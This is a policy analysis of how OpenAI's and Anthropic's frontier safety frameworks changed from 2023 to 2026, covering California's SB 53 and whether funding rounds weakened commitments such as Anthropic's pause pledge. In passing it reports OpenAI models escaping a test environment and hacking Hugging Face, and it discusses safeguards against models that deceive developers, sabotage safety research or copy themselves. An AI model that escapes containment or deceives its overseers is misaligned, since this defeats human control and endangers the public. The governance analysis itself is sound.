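OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. Some of the main changes strengthen the framework's commitments, and others weaken them.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical; release only if the risk after safeguards is medium or lower | High and Critical; release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mostly clarifies, but leaves more to judgement |
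| Proof that safeguards work | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | Report on how well each safeguard works | Strengthens |
| Models that cheat on tests or undermine safeguards | Deception tests, as part of the persuasion category | Separate research categories | Strengthens slightly |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with limits on release | Handled outside the framework | Weakens |
| Fine-tuned models | Test versions trained for misuse | Match testing to the access users will have | Weakens |
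| Unsafe release by a rival | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, under conditions | Weakens |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Weakens |

Under both the old and the revised framework, OpenAI could release a model with highly dangerous capabilities if it judged the safeguards good enough. The old framework ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, but that limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, contrasted the old limit with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models that have safeguards. This contrast makes the change look larger than it was. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work.

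The way OpenAI judges those protections changed more. In version 1, it planned to run its capability tests a second time with the safeguards on. In version 2, it calls that approach flawed. For example, a model may refuse every question in a test and still help someone who spends a week looking for a way around its refusals. Version 2 instead requires a report on the ways each serious harm could happen, the safeguards against it and how well they work. This is a better test, but OpenAI chooses the pass mark for each safeguard, and an outsider would find it harder to tell whether a model had met the standard.

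OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds. In version 1, a model reached the High level if it could help an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat. In version 2, High covers help for novices with known threats, and Critical covers help for experts with highly dangerous new ones. A model that helped experts make a new but less dangerous weapon could meet neither definition. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help used to count as Critical and is now only a subject for research. But a model now reaches the Critical level for hacking more easily, because it has to find serious flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than across all software projects.

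Both versions restrict development at the critical level, and version 2 states the duty to halt more directly. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and it rewrote the document in 2026. Outsiders can rely less on this commitment because OpenAI expected to revise it before it applied.

Under version 1 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not release a model as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country, unless safeguards reduced the risk. Under version 2, it deals with persuasion through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's reason is that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

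This is a loss, because monitoring starts after release and nothing in the framework now requires OpenAI to hold back a highly manipulative model. OpenAI's reason is still serious. An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. He offered no evidence of that motive, but the old rule did carry a commercial risk. Persuasiveness comes with general skill in conversation, so a limit on it could one day have delayed OpenAI's main product.

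In version 1 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned (trained further on specialised material) for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, to find the worst they could do. In version 2 it promises to test a model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what it would do "if the weights will be released". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still glad overall to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

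Adler is right about the commitment and has a point about "quietly". The list of changes at the end of version 2 describes this change as more detail on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities, and does not mention that the promise became narrower. There is a reasonable case for matching tests to access, since an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot retrain the model, and OpenAI must reconsider its earlier assessment if it later lets customers fine-tune a model. But someone who stole the weights could also retrain them. Under version 1, tests of unprotected models partly determined how much security those models needed, and weaker tests could lead OpenAI to guard a model less carefully than it should.

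Under the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may now lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

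The argument for this clause is that holding back a dangerous capability achieves less once anyone can get it elsewhere. Goldman and Kahn's summary, that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, leaves out most of the conditions. OpenAI must announce the change, but it decides for itself whether it has met the other conditions. If every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab could lower the others' safety standards, since each would have promised only to stay somewhat safer than it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions.

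OpenAI also replaced its planned yearly emergency drills with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. But it promised to publish test results for major releases and to investigate employees' reports that it had broken the policy. The value of publishing results depends on which models the framework covers. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

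### Did the funding round change the framework?

Investors' demands clearly helped bring about the new structure. SoftBank published how much of its investment depended on the change, OpenAI stated what investors wanted, and SoftBank paid in full after OpenAI restructured. Competition and OpenAI's own ambitions also played a part, but mainly because they made OpenAI need so much money.

OpenAI received the first $10 billion on 15 April 2025, according to SoftBank's *Toward the ASI Era*. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has the same date. This is weak evidence of a link, because SoftBank had already announced in March that it would pay in mid-April, and the condition it published applied only to the second payment. SoftBank released only a summary of the contract's terms, so an unpublished condition is possible, but none of the public documents point to one.

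OpenAI was also raising money, or waiting for money investors had promised, for most of the time between October 2024 and December 2025, so some overlap was likely in any case.

OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and other evidence supports several of them. It had called the first version's thresholds speculative, and it credited Anthropic for the idea behind its new reports and Meta for part of its new test of which risks to track. Learning therefore explains much of the restructured document. It explains the narrower promise on fine-tuning less well, because OpenAI described no failure of the old rule. As written, the clause about rivals responds to competition. OpenAI also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, which fits the explanation that labs revise their rules as their models approach the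 thresholds.

Commercial pressure may still have mattered. OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, and frequent releases help a company justify a $300 billion valuation. But competition is also a reason to release more often, and only a message, a draft or testimony could show that someone changed a clause with investors in mind. Such evidence can take years to appear. Microsoft's $92 billion target, for example, became public only in a trial three years later. For now, the only direct link between the SoftBank round and the revised framework is their dates.

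## California's SB 53 and the separate compliance frameworks

Labs can have reasons unrelated to investors for weakening a safety commitment. If a state can punish a company for breaking its own safety policy, the company has a reason to promise less in it. California gained that power on 1 January 2026, when its law SB 53 took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI each responded by writing a second safety framework for legal purposes and keeping its more detailed one as a voluntary policy.

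### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed an earlier bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, and signed this one only after changes softened it to meet industry objections, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

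The main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of unreleased models;
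- follow that framework;
- review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages them, or whether it is following the framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

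SB 53 specifies what a company's framework must cover but sets few requirements for how strict it must be. A company must explain its thresholds, but it chooses them itself, and no clause requires it to pause. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). This fits the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that state bills modelled on existing industry practice have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed to gain traction.

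Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not define how to count violations, so a safeguard that is missing for a month might count once or thirty times. Either way, the sums are small for a large lab. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes.

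New York's RAISE Act imposes the same basic duty as SB 53, to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar duties on the companies that sign it. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, but SB 53 does not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both California and the EU, includes extra commitments to comply with the Code. OpenAI promises to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code.

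### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, citing its RSP as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. It wrote that all covered models would be "legally held to this standard".

On 19 December, Anthropic published a new document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the FCF would serve as the company's framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain voluntary and describe what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

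The FCF covers more kinds of risk than the RSP. At the time, the RSP's capability thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automated AI research. The FCF has tiers for the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation.

The RSP was much stricter than the FCF about safeguards. It required particular safeguards at each capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and backed them with a commitment to pause. The FCF explains the company's approach to safeguards, but Gallagher found that it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. Because there are no required safeguards that the company could fail to provide, the FCF has no real equivalent of the pause.

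Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic meant transparency practices such as publishing test results, which the law now requires. The pause commitment was only in the company's voluntary policy, and Anthropic dropped it two months later.

SB 53 would probably not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment, even if the company had used the RSP as its legal framework. Anthropic could have changed the rule and published the new text with a justification up to 30 days later. The separate FCF did affect how the rule could be enforced while it was in force. If the RSP had been the legal framework and Anthropic had broken the rule, the attorney general could have sued, and the law would have protected safety staff who reported the breach. Anthropic has its own policy against retaliation for reporting RSP violations,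 but it can rewrite that policy.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its separate document after a dispute over whether it had violated SB 53. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from, for example, deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

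OpenAI denied this. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The wording favours the critics, because the framework's list of requirements for a "High" cybersecurity rating includes misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears beside that list, in the description of the risk. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

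On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The two frameworks differ most in what they require once a model crosses a threshold.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
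| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement | Three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation |
| Required safeguards | Particular security, misuse and misalignment standards at particular thresholds | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
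| Consequence | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels"; no explicit duty to halt development |

The new framework's second tier for hacking closely follows the old "High" threshold but omits the list of safeguards. Under the new framework, a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would have no specific safeguard to cite.

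The new framework is stronger in a few places. It covers smaller disasters, and it has no clause allowing OpenAI to lower its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model. It also covers manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its other framework, although OpenAI calls its approach to the subject "exploratory". The ban on releasing a model with unacceptable risk is a real commitment, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, which is a common weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it studied below 25% on defining risk tolerance, and noted that words like "acceptable" often came without measurable conditions.

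OpenAI's confidential filing for an IPO became public on 8 June, 11 days after the new framework. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to document how it complies with the law, so the listing may have influenced the timing. But other events were just as close. Anthropic announced its $65 billion funding round on the day OpenAI's framework came out, and the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI proposed federal legislation on 2 June that would codify state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A count of policy changes within 30 days of a funding event would include the framework, although OpenAI's stated reason for writing it was legal compliance.

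### Should the detailed promises be binding?

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that separate documents defeat the purpose of the law because Anthropic's detailed commitments are voluntary and its binding ones are vague. An independent auditor would not solve this, because a company can easily pass an audit against a document with few requirements. Gallagher wants an expert body outside the companies to write the standards, as happens with US accounting rules.

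SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, so a lab that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could still face a penalty. But it could openly break the policy without violating that ban.

The argument for separate documents is that a company should put into a legal document only what it can guarantee. SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several ways it had fallen short of its RSP. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal, but if the RSP had been its legal framework under SB 53, each lapse could have been a violation. A lab with a vaguer policy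 would have had nothing to report.

Anthropic had asked lawmakers for a narrower offence. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, it proposed making it illegal for a lab to lie about following its framework, so that enforcement would focus on deliberate misconduct. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer whom Gallagher cites, defends the law's flexibility, arguing that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

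The defence works well for testing schedules and technical standards, because a lab cannot be sure that every test will finish on time or that every safeguard will work. It works less well for a pause. The lab itself decides whether to keep training a model or release it, so it can guarantee that it will stop if its own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. If it leaves that promise out of a legal document, a more likely reason is that it might not want to bear the cost of keeping it.

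### How much liability explains

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wrote their new documents to comply with the law. That is much better evidence of a cause than the matching dates of SoftBank's payment and OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. It shows that the law led to the new documents, but not that fear of liability made them vague. Neither company cited such a fear when it announced its framework, and a document that must satisfy several legal systems may be general for practical reasons. Neither company removed anything from its voluntary policy that day.

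The fines alone would be a weak motive to comply. If a lab made 40 specific promises and had a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year, it could expect two violations that year, with penalties of at most $2 million if each counted once. A public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt more, as would an investigation of its internal records or a lawsuit from shareholders claiming it had misled them.

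Under SB 53, the state enforces whatever a company chooses to write in its framework, so a lab can reduce its legal risk by writing less. This motive does not depend on fundraising. Anthropic would have had to decide what to put in its legal framework by January 2026 even if it had needed no new money. If the law itself specified the safeguards, no lab could reduce its risk that way, and rival labs would have to bear the same costs.

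Both companies have since supported stronger rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has proposed a federal system that includes testing for catastrophic risks and licensing for the organisations that evaluate models. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A month earlier, its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. Most incidents that a company must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED reported that the law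 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

OpenAI now wanted the law to require labs to monitor models during development and strengthen their cybersecurity, even though it said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would find compliance harder to afford, but that they might also be necessary. A lab could accept expensive obligations for either reason, provided its competitors have to accept them too.

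## Anthropic, February 2026: a $30 billion round and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic acted on a similar view about expensive obligations six months before OpenAI's request to California. It announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026. On 24 February it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that holding back made little sense for one company if its rivals did not. People cite this case most often when they argue that investors' money weakens safety promises.

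### The policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published version 1.0 of the RSP on 19 September 2023, days before Amazon announced its first investment in the company. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous ones. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the matching safety level (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

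Anthropic may have published its demanding promise just before a raise to impress investors, but the political climate offers another explanation for the date. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that hopes for strict AI regulation were near their peak at the time, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, lists three aims: to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He does not list attracting investors, but he did not work at Anthropic when it made the promise.

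The pause commitment always had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, version 2.0 broadened this exception in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

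Version 2.0 also loosened some testing rules, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic raised the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between a model's abilities and the next threshold, but added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

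Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May, with version 2.2, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

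The release started a dispute over a promise Anthropic had made in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic had now published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had a defined process for changing it. Strictly speaking, Anthropic had not broken the promise, because it had withdrawn the promise less than two months before the deadline. But its web page on past versions of the policy did not clearly flag the withdrawal, and readers could find it only in a marked-up copy.

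Anthropic therefore had a record of loosening rules when it was close to having to apply them. These revisions left its central promise in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### The funding round and the new policy

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced its Series G round, which raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported the deal as complete that day. The $30 billion included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had already agreed to invest.

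Anthropic planned to spend the money on research, products and infrastructure. It reported run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $14 billion, a figure that had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. In the announcement, GIC's Choo Yong Cheen praised Anthropic for "setting a new standard for safety, performance, and scale". So at least one lead investor thought the company's reputation for safety was worth advertising, though a press release quote is poor evidence of what investors asked for in private.

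Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is too dangerous for the available safeguards | Do not train or release it | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk; delay only under conditions that depend on competitors |
| A rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if the rival reaches a threshold first | Anthropic need not meet the industry-wide standard, even if it reaches a threshold first |
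| Future safeguards | Broad standards for higher safety levels, largely undefined | A Roadmap of specific, nonbinding goals |
| Regular reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |

An appendix on competitors contains the two remaining promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

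Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. The duty to delay is therefore much narrower and harder to trigger than the old pause rule, though the consequence is similar and the board must still approve any amendment.

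Anthropic strengthened other parts of the policy. In its Risk Reports, it must assess the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why it is going ahead. It may argue that its own model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This increases the Trust's power, since the old policy only required Anthropic to consult the Trust on policy changes. An outside reviewer must also examine the report, but only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

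The Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not treat as "hard commitments". One was for Anthropic to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but the result suggests that staff can take a nonbinding goal seriously.

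Anthropic weakened its promises about the future without lowering any safeguards already in place. It made protection against theft by state-backed hackers a recommendation for the industry. The company also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories and dropped a threshold for models able to do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It has since revised the policy, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

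### The reasons Anthropic and its staff gave

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and showed little interest in safety rules. The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited, for example, a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

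Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported the remark. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a different main reason. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 because he thought the old rules were badly designed. He does not consider the poor prospects for regulation a new development. He also acknowledges that people at Anthropic give different accounts of what changed, because they had understood the original policy differently.

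His argument starts from the old policy's security requirement. People generally took the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models could dramatically accelerate AI research or substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would reach that level within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time. In that case, Anthropic would have had to pause, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

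He then argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably not make the world safer. Some companies close behind it would see the pause as an opportunity. Governments would probably ignore it because of what he calls the "grey zone", in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic had been in this position since May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a pause on such evidence would look like a false alarm. He also thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more persuasive when it comes from a company that is winning the race.

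In Karnofsky's account, the prospect of this pause was already distorting Anthropic's assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging to the company's business, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

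Finally, Karnofsky believes public goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. The RSP had pushed many teams to make it harder to trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done as much without it. ASL-4 had no such effect because the goal was so far out of reach that staff could only bet on projects unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not take effect soon.

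Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has written a private document on the circumstances that might justify one, but he doubts that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule. He also wanted to change the policy before Anthropic reached its limits, because a last-minute change would send a worse signal to other labs.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible partly because it is embarrassing for Anthropic. But instead of removing the pause, Anthropic could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that the decision was not made by people whose company stood to lose from it. Karnofsky replies that few organisations have both the expertise and enough independence from Anthropic. This explains why the company could not hand over the decision at once, but it is a weaker reason for requiring outside review only at such a high level of capability.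 Karnofsky agrees that the requirement should ideally begin earlier.

The claim that a lone pause would achieve nothing also depends on politics, which Anthropic can influence. I.M.J. McInnis, a reader whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, argued that political support for a pause partly depends on whether leading labs tell the public that one is possible and desirable. Amodei had often done the opposite in his essays. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic must, by its own reasoning, campaign harder for regulation.

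### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he prefers an open announcement to a quiet breach later. He objects mainly that the new text allows Anthropic to be the first to reach a dangerous level without the safeguards it recommends. The old text allowed this only if another developer had already done so or was about to. He expects Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse for almost any release.

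Mowshowitz also disagrees with Karnofsky about the angry reaction to the change. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is dishonourable. Mowshowitz argues that the anger enforced the commitment. His argument is stronger, because no court could enforce the RSP and the board could rewrite it. If critics had treated every revision as a fresh question, Anthropic would have faced almost no consequences for abandoning a promise.

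Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what its staff told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. In a public exchange, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger insisted that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused a critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

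Habryka had also warned employees that they could not protect against state-backed hackers, and he says they dismissed the warning. Yet he agrees with the decision to abandon the old policy, which he thinks Anthropic should never have published. He wants people to hold the company accountable for making a promise it could not keep.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, accepts much of this criticism. He wrote that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He also acknowledged that the RSP had helped somewhat with recruitment. Anthropic's conduct is close to the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because it used the promise to help attract worried researchers, then withdrew it on seeing what it would have to give up to keep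 it.

There is much less evidence that the promise attracted investors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, thought it plausible that Anthropic had used its commitments to win over safety-minded investors, but could not confirm it. Thomas declined to comment on internal fundraising.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, reacted negatively to the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exit when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier by pausing, and the exit would have given it an incentive to understate how much risk it was adding. They also valued the new reports, especially those on models that a company uses internally before release.

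Their support has limits. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other labs will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. The loss of the pause commitment worries them less than it worries others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. If investors shared that doubt, they had little reason to demand that Anthropic drop the commitment.

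Amodei was still defending the change in October, when he replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had included version 3.0 in a list of criticisms. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that Anthropic needed the flexibility and had made sacrifices for safety elsewhere, including strict biological safeguards.

### How much did the money matter?

The Series G cannot have given Anthropic the idea of changing the policy, so the twelve-day gap between the two is less revealing than it looks. Karnofsky began pushing for the change a year before the round. Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months before publication.

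A year of drafting does not rule out a role for fundraising more generally, since Anthropic also raised money during that year. Coatue first invested in 2025, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments before the Series G. The final decision may also have come late. Mowshowitz received confirmation that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", and the Roadmap goal on testing weapons safeguards is dated 19 February, a week after Anthropic announced the round.

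The order of events does not settle the matter either. If investors had insisted on removing the pause commitment, they would probably have wanted Anthropic to remove it, or at least agree to, before they paid. If Anthropic had feared that some investors would object, it would have had a reason to wait until the round closed. No public document or testimony supports either explanation, and Karnofsky wishes the change had come much sooner. For OpenAI's restructuring, by contrast, SoftBank published a condition and stated how much money depended on it.

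A lab can face commercial pressure even if no investor asks for anything. Suppose a pause had stopped Anthropic's revenue growth for six months from February 2026. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, run-rate revenue would otherwise have risen from $14 billion to about $44 billion, so the pause would have cost about $30 billion in run-rate revenue. A year earlier, when run-rate revenue was at most $1.4 billion, the same pause would have cost about $3 billion. These figures overstate the loss, because Anthropic could have kept selling its existing models and some growth would have continued. But they show how quickly the cost of keeping the promise could rise while Anthropic debated it.

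Managers can see this without investors pointing it out. Karnofsky openly weighs safety against commercial cost and wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He argues that this serves safety, because a company that ignored its business needs would stop being competitive and others would not copy its practices. Investors appear in his argument as a resource for rivals, since he expected that a unilateral pause would probably help other developers raise money and recruit staff.

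Kaplan's explanation is about competition, but Anthropic's ability to compete is tied to its financing. It needs capital to stay at the frontier, and its position there helps it attract investors. A lab with guaranteed funding would still worry about falling behind, but it would have less to lose.

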